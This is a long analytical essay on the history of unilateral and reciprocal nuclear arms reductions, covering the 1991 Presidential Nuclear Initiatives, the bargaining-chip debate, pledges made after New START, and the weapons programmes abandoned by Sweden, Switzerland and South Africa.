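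### Whether anyone took advantage

There is little sign that Western governments exploited either set of cuts. The United States shrank its own army from 1.1 million men in 1955 to 899,000 in 1958. NATO used Gorbachev's cut as a starting point for demanding further cuts, but in open negotiations where the Soviet Union could have refused.

The Soviet Union lost its position in Eastern Europe within a year of Gorbachev's UN speech, as communist governments there fell. The troop cuts were not the main reason, since only three of the 30 Soviet divisions in the region had left by September 1989 and 24 were due to stay. Khrushchev had crushed the Hungarian uprising six months after announcing a cut more than twice the size of Gorbachev's. Gorbachev still had the means to suppress the opposition by force but chose not to. His withdrawals may have encouraged opposition movements by making it seem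 less likely that he would.

The treaty had set equal limits for the two alliances, but the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991. This left the Soviet Union with fewer tanks than NATO, because it had to share its side's allowance with former allies.

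## The 1991 nuclear withdrawals and other matching pledges without a treaty

In the autumn of 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union began withdrawing most of their tactical nuclear weapons, meant for battlefield or regional use, without negotiating a treaty. President Bush announced American cuts on 27 September and invited the Soviet Union to make similar ones. Gorbachev answered on 5 October with his own. In January 1992 Bush and Boris Yeltsin, by then the leader of an independent Russia, each announced more. The exchange became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

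In an exchange like this, each government chooses the cuts it is willing to make and says which cuts it would like in return, without signing anything. No parliament has to approve the lists. Bush and Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited long-range nuclear weapons, in July 1991 after almost ten years of negotiation, and it allowed seven more years for the cuts. Bush's government prepared his September list in about three weeks.

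### The August coup and Bush's list

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to take power. They failed within three days, but American officials spent those days worrying about who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Bush said afterwards he did not think the risk of an attack on the United States had risen, but he said the two countries could do more to keep Soviet warheads safe. Soviet forces kept tactical warheads in republics that were about to break away. START did not cover these weapons, and the Soviet Union might not last long enough to negotiate another treaty.

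On 5 September Bush told the National Security Council he wanted proposals that "would put us on the offense", according to *Unilateral U.S. Nuclear Pullback In 1991 Matched By Rapid Soviet Cuts* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2016), a collection of declassified papers from both governments. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, suggested giving up all tactical nuclear weapons except those carried by aircraft.

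In his speech Bush promised to destroy all American nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles, and to remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. He took strategic bombers off alert, as well as the long-range missiles due to be retired under START. He also cancelled several new weapons, including a nuclear missile for bombers and the mobile versions of two land-based missiles.

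### Why Bush would have acted anyway

Bush said he would make these cuts whether or not the Soviet Union responded, and he gave up little by making most of them. The federal deficit had reached $200 billion by 1990, and the Senate had already voted to stop some of the programmes he cancelled. Some in the Navy wanted nuclear cruise missiles removed from their surface ships. Bidgood and Revill report that Scowcroft thought one of the cancelled missiles was "a terrible program". Precise conventional weapons had also just proved effective in the Gulf War, which may have made small nuclear weapons seem less necessary.

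Allies wanted many of the weapons gone too. Germany had recently reunified, and the short-range missiles and shells based there would have exploded on German soil if fired. South Korea wanted a smaller American nuclear presence while it pursued talks with North Korea. The Navy had trouble visiting ports in Japan and New Zealand, where many people objected to nuclear weapons.

Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, was less keen because he and his staff believed that tactical weapons on land and at sea reassured allies and helped deter attacks on them. But Susan Koch, an American official who later wrote a history of the initiatives, recalled that "No" was "not an option", because Bush plainly meant to go ahead.

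Bush mainly wanted to secure the Soviet warheads, which he could do only if Gorbachev cooperated. But if Gorbachev had refused, the United States would have lost little beyond weapons it was ready to give up. Bush's proposals also suited American strengths. They left out the missiles on American strategic submarines but asked the Soviet Union to negotiate away all land-based missiles with several warheads, which made up a larger share of Soviet forces than of American ones.

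### Persuading the Soviet military

Bush took more care over the announcement than Gorbachev had taken with his test halt in 1985. He sent Gorbachev a letter, had an American diplomat in Moscow brief him, and telephoned him on the morning of the speech. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1991), Gorbachev first checked that the American steps were unilateral. He said he would answer only "in principle" because much still needed clarifying, but his answer was positive. They then agreed on how Bush would describe Gorbachev's reaction. Gorbachev could therefore welcome the proposal publicly without committing to any particular cut.

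Several senior Soviet officers suspected a trick. Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, mocked them in his diary for thinking that Bush wanted to "deceive and humiliate us". He eventually persuaded them otherwise, and Gorbachev kept them in the room while he spoke to Bush.

Savranskaya and Blanton found that the Soviet generals had their own reason to agree, because they saw the value of pulling tactical weapons out of republics on the verge of independence, especially Ukraine. The Soviet Union had also wanted limits on naval nuclear weapons for years, but the Americans had always refused. Bush was now offering something close to what Gorbachev had proposed to him in 1989.

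There is less evidence that the generals agreed in order to save money. Bidgood and Revill cite a Soviet estimate that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles, but an official wrote it on 16 October, 11 days after Gorbachev's reply. It also included savings from a large cut in the army, so it does not show how much the nuclear cuts alone would save. The generals very likely knew in September that the country was short of money, but their worry about the republics better explains why they accepted some cuts and resisted others.

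Gorbachev's advisers also considered giving up the strategic bombers, which made up only about 3 per cent of Soviet strategic forces. Some advisers called the newest model a flying coffin. But the defence minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, came from the air force and had the idea dropped, according to the diary entry published by the National Security Archive. Gorbachev then hurried to announce his reply on television because an American delegation was arriving in Moscow and he did not want to seem to be acting on its orders.

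### What each side promised

Gorbachev matched most of Bush's cuts to tactical weapons and added categories that Bush had not mentioned. *Excerpt from the Anatoly S Chernyaev Diary* records that on 29 October he gave Bush a paper with deadlines for destroying the Soviet weapons.

| Weapon | American pledge | Soviet pledge | Soviet deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles | Destroy all | Destroy all | 2000 |
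| Nuclear mines | Not on Bush's list | Destroy all | 1998 |
| Warheads for air-defence missiles | Not on Bush's list | Store all centrally, destroy some | 1996 |
| Weapons for ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft | Withdraw all, destroy many, store the rest | Withdraw all, destroy some, store the rest | 1995 |
| Weapons for other tactical aircraft | Keep | Keep, but store if the United States does the same | None |

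Gorbachev also promised to take 503 long-range missiles off alert and to cut Soviet strategic warheads to 5,000, instead of the 6,000 START allowed. Besides the halt to nuclear testing, he announced a cut of 700,000 troops. American analysts noticed that he was counting reductions since September 1990, so his figures included some missiles the Soviet Union had already deactivated, according to The Black Vault's *Gorbachev’s Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*.

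Gorbachev did not agree to scrap all land-based missiles with several warheads. Soviet negotiators calculated that this would leave the United States with twice as many strategic warheads as the Soviet Union, because so many American warheads were on submarines. Bush tried to meet the objection in his second round of proposals, on 28 January 1992. He offered to cut the warheads on American submarine missiles by about a third if Russia and the other former Soviet republics gave up their multiple-warhead missiles on land. He also ended production of the B-2 bomber after 20 aircraft and cancelled the small land-based missile.

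Yeltsin replied the next day, confirming Gorbachev's pledges in Russia's name and giving amounts where Gorbachev had said only "some". Russia would eliminate a third of its tactical warheads for the navy, and half of those for air-defence missiles and tactical aircraft. The two presidents dealt with multiple-warhead missiles in another treaty, START II, which they signed in January 1993 but never took effect. Matching pledges had worked for weapons that each side was willing to lose, but the two governments went back to bargaining over missiles whose numbers each side compared closely with the other's.

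### How many weapons went

According to NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, the initiatives took perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons out of service. NTI calls these the deepest reductions in nuclear arsenals to date. The United States contributed by far the smaller share, which included about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 warheads for the Lance missile, all to be destroyed, and about 500 weapons that the Navy removed from its vessels. Bush announced in July 1992 that the United States had finished withdrawing its ground-launched and naval weapons.

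Nobody has published a reliable count for the Soviet side, and even estimates of its tactical stock in 1991 range from about 13,000 warheads to almost 22,000. But by May 1992 the former Soviet military had moved the tactical weapons in the other republics to Russia. This was probably the most valuable result, because it left Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan with no tactical warheads to lose or bargain over. The transfer depended on both Gorbachev's pledge and the republics' cooperation. American officials had visited the republics' representatives in October 1991 and warned them against taking control of nuclear weapons.

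### No definitions and no inspectors

The governments had not negotiated a text, so they had not agreed on what their words meant. American and Soviet officials discussed the difference between dismantling a warhead and destroying it only after both presidents had spoken. A dismantled warhead can be rebuilt later if the government keeps the nuclear material. Bush and Gorbachev also used the words "many" and "some" for the naval weapons, which left each side free to decide how many to destroy.

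The lack of verification was partly an American choice. When Soviet negotiators asked on 6 October about sharing information on how each side destroyed warheads, the Americans insisted that the steps were unilateral. A Pentagon paper later that month ruled out exchanging information, except for non-sensitive material on storing and transporting weapons safely. This protected American secrets and kept the withdrawals moving quickly, but it also left the United States unable to check how many warheads Russia destroyed.

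The pledges had no legal force either, and the American military planned for the possibility of reversing them. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff repeatedly told commanders in one telegram that the United States would retain the ability to use the naval weapons it was storing, and he asked for plans that included redeploying them. The Navy eventually retired its nuclear cruise missile, but in 2023 Congress ordered a new one for submarines, and no 1991 pledge legally prevents the United States from deploying it.

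### The dispute over Russia's tactical weapons

In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, said that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its pledges. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the pledges had been goodwill gestures, not obligations, and that Russia was carrying them out. Neither government could prove its case, because there was no agreed count of the weapons from 1991 and there had been no inspections since.

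The charge is strongest for ground-launched missiles. Gorbachev promised to eliminate every warhead for tactical missiles, and Yeltsin repeated the promise. In 2023 Putin said that Russia had given Belarus Iskander short-range missiles, which can carry nuclear weapons, and was moving tactical warheads there. If Russia has warheads for these missiles, as Putin implied, it is now breaking that part of the pledge, even if it once kept it.

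The United States has about 200 tactical warheads, all of them bombs for aircraft, and outside analysts think it keeps roughly half of them in Europe. In recent years American officials have estimated that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000. Even the highest recent estimate is less than a sixth of the lowest estimate of the Soviet stock in 1991. The initiatives were not the only cause of this decline, since Soviet warheads wore out sooner than American ones and Russia in the 1990s could not have afforded to replace so many. But the initiatives probably made the cuts faster and brought the weapons under central control sooner.

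### Russia's missile pledge of 2019

On 1 February 2019 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the 1987 treaty banning American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. His government said Russia had already broken it by deploying the 9M729 cruise missile. The next day Putin promised that Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. That September he wrote to the leaders of several dozen countries to explain the offer. In October 2020 he added that the disputed missile was not in European Russia, and offered mutual inspections.

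The United States showed no interest in discussing the offer until early 2022. In the American view, Russia had already done what Putin was promising not to do first. He had tried to answer this objection before announcing the pledge by having the missile displayed to foreign officials in January 2019, but most NATO governments ignored the event. The two governments mainly disagreed about how far the missile could fly, which a display could not have settled.

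Russia kept the pledge formally in place until August 2025. By then the United States had tested missiles of the same kind and temporarily deployed some abroad. Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian analyst who contributed to Bidgood and Revill's study, argues that the pledge slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat, because Russia deployed no such missiles on any meaningful scale while it lasted. He accepts that a sceptic could attribute this to a lack of factories rather than to restraint.

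Stefanovich's argument also depends on what counts as deployment. In November 2024, while Putin's pledge was still in force, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. Stefanovich calls this a test under battle conditions and dates the missile's deployment to December 2025, when Russia stationed it in Belarus. That distinction is unlikely to reassure a country under attack from the missile. Putin's pledge gained a little time at most. Unlike Bush in 1991, he offered to hold back only as long as his rival did.

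### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. It allowed each country 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia had offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too. Perry World House (2026), an institute at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to extend the treaty mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American worries about China's nuclear build-up.

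Just after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. In March, Stefanovich thought that both were "somewhat informally observing" the treaty's limits. But when the six months were up, Kommersant reported that the two sides were not talking. The American government wanted a better agreement that included China, and Russia saw no point in making further proposals. In November, the leaders of Russia's military alliance of former Soviet states still regretted that Russia's offer to keep the New START status quo had not been implemented, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START Not Implemented* (2026).

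Russia still says it will respect the limits as long as the United States does, but the American government has never formally answered the offer, according to Lewis (2026) in *The 700 Club*. He thinks ignoring the proposal offended the Russians more than a flat refusal would have. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, conceded in July that the United States had not officially announced any increase in warheads. But he said it had confirmed it was ready to load stored warheads back onto its forces and to convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons, as Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported.

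So far neither country has had to give up much to stay within the limit on missiles and bombers. In September 2022, when they last exchanged figures, the United States had 659 deployed and Russia 540. The warhead limit is harder to check, because satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. American and Russian inspectors have not visited each other's bases under the treaty since 2020. Either country could therefore exceed the old warhead limit without the other knowing for certain.

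On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed at a meeting in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no limits. Lewis proposes that each of them promise to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers as long as the other two do. All three are already under that number, by his count, and satellites could be used to check compliance. The American government suggested a similar political pledge in late 2009, when START was about to expire. Russia refused, partly because its law required a ratified treaty before foreign inspectors could enter. A pledge without inspections would avoid that problem. Lewis concedes that his limit would not stop China from catching up with the other two in warheads. He wants it mainly to give the three governments time to talk before they commit to building more weapons.

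## The argument that weapons should be kept as bargaining chips

In 1991 Bush gave up most American tactical nuclear weapons without first asking for anything in return. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has proposed that the United States withdraw those still in Europe and then negotiate with Russia over the rest. In *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*, Cooper (2025), a former Pentagon arms control official, objects that this "has the order backwards". He thinks Russia would have no reason to accept limits once the United States had limited itself, so he would keep the weapons to trade for a concession.

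### What the argument assumes

If a state gives up a weapon unilaterally, its rival gets what it wanted without limiting its own weapons, and the state has nothing left to offer in exchange for such a limit. If the state keeps the weapon, or starts to build one, the rival has to consider what an arms race would cost and whether it could win. A treaty becomes attractive once the rival expects the race to end in a stalemate. Cooper compares a government that pleads for arms control to a homeowner who lets a buyer learn that he is desperate to sell.

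Cooper supports this with the two countries' changing views of a nuclear freeze. In 1967 the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and proposed that both sides stop building them, but the Soviet Union refused because it was catching up. By the early 1980s, in Cooper's view, the Soviet Union was ahead. It now favoured a freeze, and the Reagan administration opposed one.

A weapon works as a bargaining chip only if the rival fears it, the owner is willing to give it up, and the rival was not about to limit itself anyway. The first two conditions conflict. A government frightens its rival by insisting that it needs the weapon, and the more people it convinces at home, the harder the weapon is to trade away. Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, points out that a system can hardly be both proof of commitment and expendable.

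### Safeguard and the treaty of 1972

In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both give up defences against long-range missiles. The Soviet Union, which seemed to be ahead, refused. The United States kept working on its own system, which President Nixon redesigned in 1969 to protect missile and bomber bases and renamed Safeguard. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each. Two years later they reduced the limit to one site.

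Cooper thinks the American programme helped change Soviet minds, and some officials expected it to. In January 1970 the Department of State warned that if Safeguard looked unlikely to go ahead, the Soviet incentive to negotiate might shrink "almost to the vanishing point". But the department doubted that delaying the second phase would do much harm while construction of the first continued.

Safeguard was a weak bargaining chip, however. In August 1969 the Senate came within one vote of refusing to pay for it, and Vice President Spiro Agnew had to break the tie. An American official conceded in *Special SALT Brief* (1972) that the full system could not have passed Congress "under any circumstances", and that a four-site version tended to find support only as a bargaining chip. Woolf thinks Soviet leaders probably knew this and may have discounted the system as a result.

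According to the National Security Archive, the Soviets also wanted a limit because they had concluded that a race in missile defences was not in their interest. In 1970 the United States proposed restricting defences to the two capitals. Kissinger apparently expected a refusal, but the Soviets wanted tight limits, and the proposal would let them keep the system they had around Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger then backed away from their own offer and spent the next year or so arguing for more sites. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* shows that they had wanted a limited defence from the start.

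Nixon and Kissinger hoped to use Safeguard to get a limit on Soviet offensive missiles, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. They got a temporary freeze on the number of launchers. Scoville (1977), in *The Politics of Achieving Meaningful Arms Control*, argues that the Soviet Union gave up little by agreeing to this, because it had already built about 1,600 land-based missiles, apparently all it wanted.

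Even so, the United States did well out of the trade. It closed its only Safeguard site soon after opening it because the site was not worth the money. Without the treaty, it might have ended up with no missile defence of its own and no limit on the Soviet one. It is much less certain that the United States needed Safeguard to get the treaty, since Soviet leaders seem to have wanted strict limits more than Nixon did.

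### The missiles of 1983 and the treaty of 1987

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. NATO had no comparable missile in Europe that could reach Soviet territory. In December 1979 it announced that it would deploy almost 600 American missiles starting in 1983 and seek a treaty in the meantime. Reagan offered in November 1981 to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its intermediate-range missiles.

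The Soviet Union refused, and walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983. In January 1985 it agreed to return. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, which Trump decided to leave in 2019. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,750 missiles and the United States 846.

This case supports the argument better than any other, because Moscow accepted after the deployment roughly what it had rejected before. Cooper interviewed American officials who had worked on the talks, and several credited the missiles with this change. One, Elaine Bunn, called the deployments "absolutely essential". Ronald Lehman, who served on the National Security Council staff, said that Soviet negotiators became serious even before Gorbachev took power, once they saw that they had failed to block the missiles.

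Woolf replies that the Soviets first reacted to the missiles by leaving the talks, and that the talks made real progress only in 1986, under Gorbachev, who wanted to reform his country and reduce its military burden. Between October 1986 and June 1987 he offered to remove the missiles from Europe, then to add shorter-range ones, and finally to ban both kinds everywhere. Cooper answers that the Soviets returned to the talks two months before Gorbachev took office. That is a fair point about why the talks resumed, but it does not explain the terms. The new talks also covered weapons in space, so Soviet worry about American missile defences may have mattered as much as the missiles in Europe.

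The American participants knew what Soviet negotiators did, but not how Soviet leaders reached their decisions. Pavel Podvig, a Russian arms control expert who has worked from Soviet documents, gives more weight to Gorbachev's wider aims, as Woolf does. Dodge (2026) works at the same hawkish think tank as Trachtenberg but lends this view some support, arguing that arms control usually advances after political hostility has eased, not the other way round.

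The American missile deployments probably made it easier for Gorbachev to accept a total ban, since he could show his generals that the missiles aimed at Soviet territory would go too. But he might have cut the SS-20s even without the deployments. A year after signing the treaty, he gave up 10,000 tanks without asking for anything in return.

It is also unclear how willing the Americans were to trade away their missiles. NATO had said it needed new missiles even if the Soviet Union limited the SS-20. Some insiders still believe that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind the total ban, proposed it because he expected Moscow to refuse.

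### A chip that Reagan would not trade

Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his missile defence programme, in March 1983. Many critics thought it would make arms control impossible unless he bargained it away. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev offered very deep nuclear cuts in exchange for limits on SDI, and Reagan refused. Dodge (2023), in *Commemorating the Fortieth Anniversary of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative Speech*, notes that the INF Treaty still followed, and that talks on long-range weapons were well under way when he left office.

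The critics' error does not show that SDI succeeded as a bargaining chip. In early 1987 Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition of the INF Treaty, so he gave up his missiles without getting the concession he had wanted. SDI could have helped only by frightening him into agreement, and Podvig found that it complicated the negotiations more than it advanced them. Reagan's refusal to trade SDI at Reykjavik may have prevented a much larger agreement. American governments have remained reluctant to bargain over missile defence, and a commentary in War on the Rocks urges them to stop treating it as "sacrosanct".

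### The B-1 and the neutron bomb

People who favour keeping weapons as bargaining chips often cite two decisions by President Jimmy Carter. In June 1977 he cancelled production of the B-1, a new long-range bomber, and in April 1978 he deferred production of the neutron bomb. The Soviet Union made no concession in return for either and continued its build-up.

Carter's cancellation of the B-1 bomber was an ambiguous case of restraint. Harold Brown, his defence secretary, supported it but recommended arming the older B-52 bombers with low-flying cruise missiles. Brown also approved work on stealth technology, which makes aircraft hard to detect by radar, according to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office. Two analysts quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2010) estimated in 1977 that the Soviet Union would have to spend $10 billion to $15 billion on air defences to counter American cruise missiles. To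 Soviet leaders, the cancellation must have looked like a switch from one weapon to another. Carter also asked for nothing in exchange, and Reagan later revived the bomber.

The neutron bomb was a small nuclear weapon that released more of its energy as radiation and less as blast. NATO planners wanted it to kill Soviet tank crews in Germany with less damage to the towns around them. Carter tried to use it as a bargaining chip when he deferred it, saying that his final decision would depend partly on Soviet restraint. But he did not say which Soviet step would be enough. Many West Europeans also opposed the weapon, so Soviet leaders could reasonably hope that it would never reach Germany whatever they did. The case supports the argument's first premise, that a rival will not make concessions for something it expects to get anyway, but it is poor evidence that Carter gave up a good bargaining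 chip.

Reagan ordered production in 1981 but kept the weapons in the United States. They were among the artillery shells and Lance warheads that Bush gave up ten years later.

In 1979 Brown told the House Budget Committee that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build", and the remark became the standard verdict on these years. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that his successor, Caspar Weinberger, quoted a slightly different version to the Senate in January 1981. Weinberger then said that an American build-up was "the best way to get the Soviets to stop". But if the Soviet Union kept building whatever America did, a build-up would not stop it either, so Brown's remark is as much a problem for the bargaining-chip argument as for the argument for restraint.

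### How chips gain supporters

Hayes (1974), in *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race*, explains why governments find bargaining chips hard to trade. No competent rival will give up something for nothing, so the owner has to make the weapon credible by testing it, spending money on it and defending it in public. In the process, officers, contractors and politicians come to believe in it. The rival also needs chips of its own to offset the first.

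The sea-launched cruise missile is a good example. In 1972, the Pentagon began the first US long-range cruise missile programme since the 1950s, just after the first missile agreements had left such weapons unrestricted. Scoville, a former CIA official, reports that Kissinger supported the missile as a bargaining chip for the next round of talks and was later surprised that the Pentagon would "fall in love" with it.

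By the mid-1970s Kissinger was arguing over the Tomahawk missile with the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, who wanted it for striking Murmansk if Soviet forces invaded northern Norway. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger complains that a conventional version could not destroy anything there. In early 1976 he tentatively agreed with the Soviets to ban the Tomahawk from submarines and allow only ten on each of ten cruisers, according to the Naval Submarine League. The deal fell through, and the Navy kept the missile. No treaty ever removed the nuclear version from American ships, and Bush withdrew it unilaterally in 1991.

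The MX, a large land-based missile, had a similar history. Reagan's administration defended it in Congress as a bargaining chip, but Woolf finds no evidence that the administration planned to give it up. The START treaty of 1991 did not restrain the missile. Bush cancelled the rail-mobile MX and the smaller Midgetman missile in his unilateral announcements after signing the treaty, although Cooper credits START with ending both.

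Negotiations can also encourage countries to build weapons while the talks last. In July 1974 the two governments agreed to ban underground tests above 150,000 tons, but only from the end of March 1976. Scoville says the United States carried out 15 such tests before the deadline, compared with three in the three years before the agreement. Rivals also copied some bargaining chips, and the copying of multiple-warhead missiles did the most damage. By 1985 Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of arms control theory, thought it often looked as if the negotiations were "driving the arms race", according to Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013).

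Scoville wanted each country to stop a programme first and negotiate afterwards to make the halt permanent. He cites Kennedy's 1963 pledge on atmospheric testing and Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, each of which preceded a treaty. But he infers cause from sequence, as Woolf criticises defenders of bargaining chips for doing, and both treaties had other causes as well.

### When a trade is worth waiting for

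The inequality set out earlier can be adapted to compare the two policies. Let S be what the state gains on its own account by losing the weapon, which is C + R + D − L. Let q be the chance that holding the weapon leads to a trade, and K the cost of waiting, including anything the rival builds in the meantime. Measured against a stalemate in which both sides keep their weapons, the expected gains are:

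Giving the weapon up: S + p1G

Holding it for a trade: q(S + G) − K

Suppose G is 10, a trade has a 50 per cent chance of success, and the rival has a 30 per cent chance of following a unilateral step. If the weapon matters to its owner and S is −3, giving it up gains nothing on average, while holding it gains 3.5 minus the loss from waiting. If the owner would be better off without the weapon and S is 2, giving it up gains 5 and holding it gains 6 minus the loss from waiting, so even a modest delay makes holding it the worse choice.

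Holding a weapon for trade therefore makes most sense when the owner would be content to keep it if the talks failed. Armed forces most resist trading such weapons, so the political leadership must be strong enough to overrule them. The rival must believe that the weapon will be deployed, and must be much more likely to make concessions in return for its removal than to follow a unilateral example. NATO's missiles came closest to meeting these conditions. NATO wanted the missiles, announced their deployment four years ahead and, from 1981, offered a specific trade. Bush's tactical weapons in 1991 did not meet the conditions, because he wanted most of the weapons gone and the Soviet Union might have broken up before anyone could negotiate a trade.

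Cooper now wants the United States to keep developing its new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, partly as leverage over Russia and China. The history of the Tomahawk suggests that a president who intends to trade the missile away should state what the United States wants in return before the Navy comes to depend on it.

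## Nuclear programmes given up by Sweden, Switzerland and South Africa

Sweden, Switzerland and South Africa each ended a nuclear weapons programme without receiving a concession in return. Sweden and Switzerland stopped before they had a bomb, while South Africa built six and dismantled them. Barletta and Ellington (1999) write in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that no other country had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled its whole programme.

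A state that stops before building a bomb gives up the option of having one, and outsiders mainly need to check that the work has not resumed. A state that dismantles finished bombs also has to convince others that it has not hidden one, so inspectors must work out how much bomb material it ever made, which can mean tracing production back decades.

### Sweden

Sweden's defence research institute began studying the atomic bomb in 1945, soon after the attack on Hiroshima. Its scientists planned to get plutonium from reactors that Sweden was going to build anyway for heat and electricity. In 1954 the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, said publicly that Sweden needed nuclear weapons. Military planners later envisaged about 100 small ones, mainly for use against a Soviet invasion force.

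Sweden's governing Social Democrats were divided over whether to build a nuclear bomb. Prime Minister Tage Erlander was at first open to the idea, but his foreign minister, Östen Undén, and the party's women's federation opposed it. The government postponed the decision. In 1958 it refused to pay for research on building a bomb but funded more research on protection against one. This research also taught scientists a good deal about how to cause a nuclear explosion, so weapons work continued as protection research. By the mid-1960s the scientists probably knew enough to design a weapon, but Sweden had no supply of plutonium for it.

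By then many officers had lost interest. The bomb would have come out of the same budget as aircraft, ships and tanks, and the air force had an expensive new fighter, the Viggen, to pay for. Sweden was officially neutral, but its military cooperated secretly with NATO countries, and many planners expected American help if the Soviet Union attacked. The United States also offered reactor technology and fuel on good terms, which weakened the case for the Swedish-designed reactors that could have supplied the plutonium.

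Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections. Sweden ended its remaining weapons work in 1972. The treaty mostly confirmed a choice Sweden had already made by putting off a decision on whether to build nuclear weapons.

### Switzerland

The Swiss government set up an atomic energy commission in 1945 and secretly told it to study how Switzerland might build a bomb. In July 1958 the government announced that the army should have nuclear weapons. Swiss voters rejected a ban on nuclear weapons in 1962, and in May 1963 they voted by 62 to 38 per cent against requiring a referendum before the army could acquire them.

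Switzerland never got as far as Sweden, because it had no plant for making bomb material. Money was also short. In 1964 parliament learned that the Mirage fighter, which could have carried a Swiss bomb, was far over budget, and cut the order from 100 aircraft to 57. Switzerland signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 but did not ratify it until 1977. A small committee went on studying nuclear weapons until the government dissolved it in 1988.

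In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite calls this behaviour nuclear hedging, in which a state keeps the ability to build a bomb fairly soon but does not build one. Switzerland spent little on its hedge, which by the end was not very useful.

### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa mined uranium and in the 1960s developed its own way of enriching it. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In 1971 a minister approved secret research on nuclear explosives for mining. Insiders disagree about when this became a weapons programme. President F. W. de Klerk, who gave up the bombs, dated the decision to build them to 1974 in *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993). Stumpf (1995), who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that dismantled the weapons, said the official aim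 was peaceful until about 1977.

In the summer of 1977 Soviet satellites photographed a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and the Soviet government alerted the United States. President Jimmy Carter cared most about preventing a test. If the South Africans "have to lie about what their plans were, let them do so", he wrote on a memo quoted in *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a study of foreign efforts to coerce South Africa. The South African government abandoned the site and promised that it did not intend to develop nuclear explosives, but it continued to develop them.

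South Africa finished its first bomb in November 1979, intended only for an underground demonstration. The state arms company, Armscor, then built five that aircraft could carry. All six used the simplest design, in which a gun barrel fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Each would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

The South African government did not plan to use its nuclear weapons in battle, since it expected massive retaliation if it did. Stumpf describes a three-phase strategy that the prime minister approved in 1978. In the first phase, South Africa would neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. In the second, if Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would privately tell the United States or another major power, hoping to frighten that power into intervening. In the third, if nobody intervened, it would reveal the weapons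 publicly or test one. The bombs were therefore meant more to pressure Western governments than to threaten the Cuban troops South Africa was fighting in Angola. South Africa never went beyond the first phase, so nobody knows whether the strategy would have worked. *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman 2001), which draws on interviews with dozens of South African officials, found that the threat to the country was remote and that nuclear deterrence was of limited use against it.

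### De Klerk's order

In December 1988 South Africa, Cuba and Angola signed an agreement under which 50,000 Cuban troops would leave Angola and neighbouring Namibia would become independent. De Klerk became president the following September. That month he told senior aides that South Africa could end its isolation only by dismantling both the bomb and apartheid. In November an expert committee recommended scrapping the weapons, and the government stopped production. De Klerk gave the written order to dismantle them on 26 February 1990, two weeks after releasing Nelson Mandela, the leader of the African National Congress, from prison.

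South African officials considered two ways to dismantle the country's bombs. They could remove half of every bomb first, which would have disarmed the country quickly, or take the bombs apart one at a time. Barletta and Ellington report that de Klerk chose the slower method, which left South Africa with a deterrent until the last weapon was gone. Wynand Mouton, a retired physics professor who audited the work, thought the slower pace would also help the staff get used to destroying what they had built.

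South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. Armscor returned the last of the uranium to the Atomic Energy Corporation on the night of 5 September, before the country's inspection agreement took effect on 16 September.

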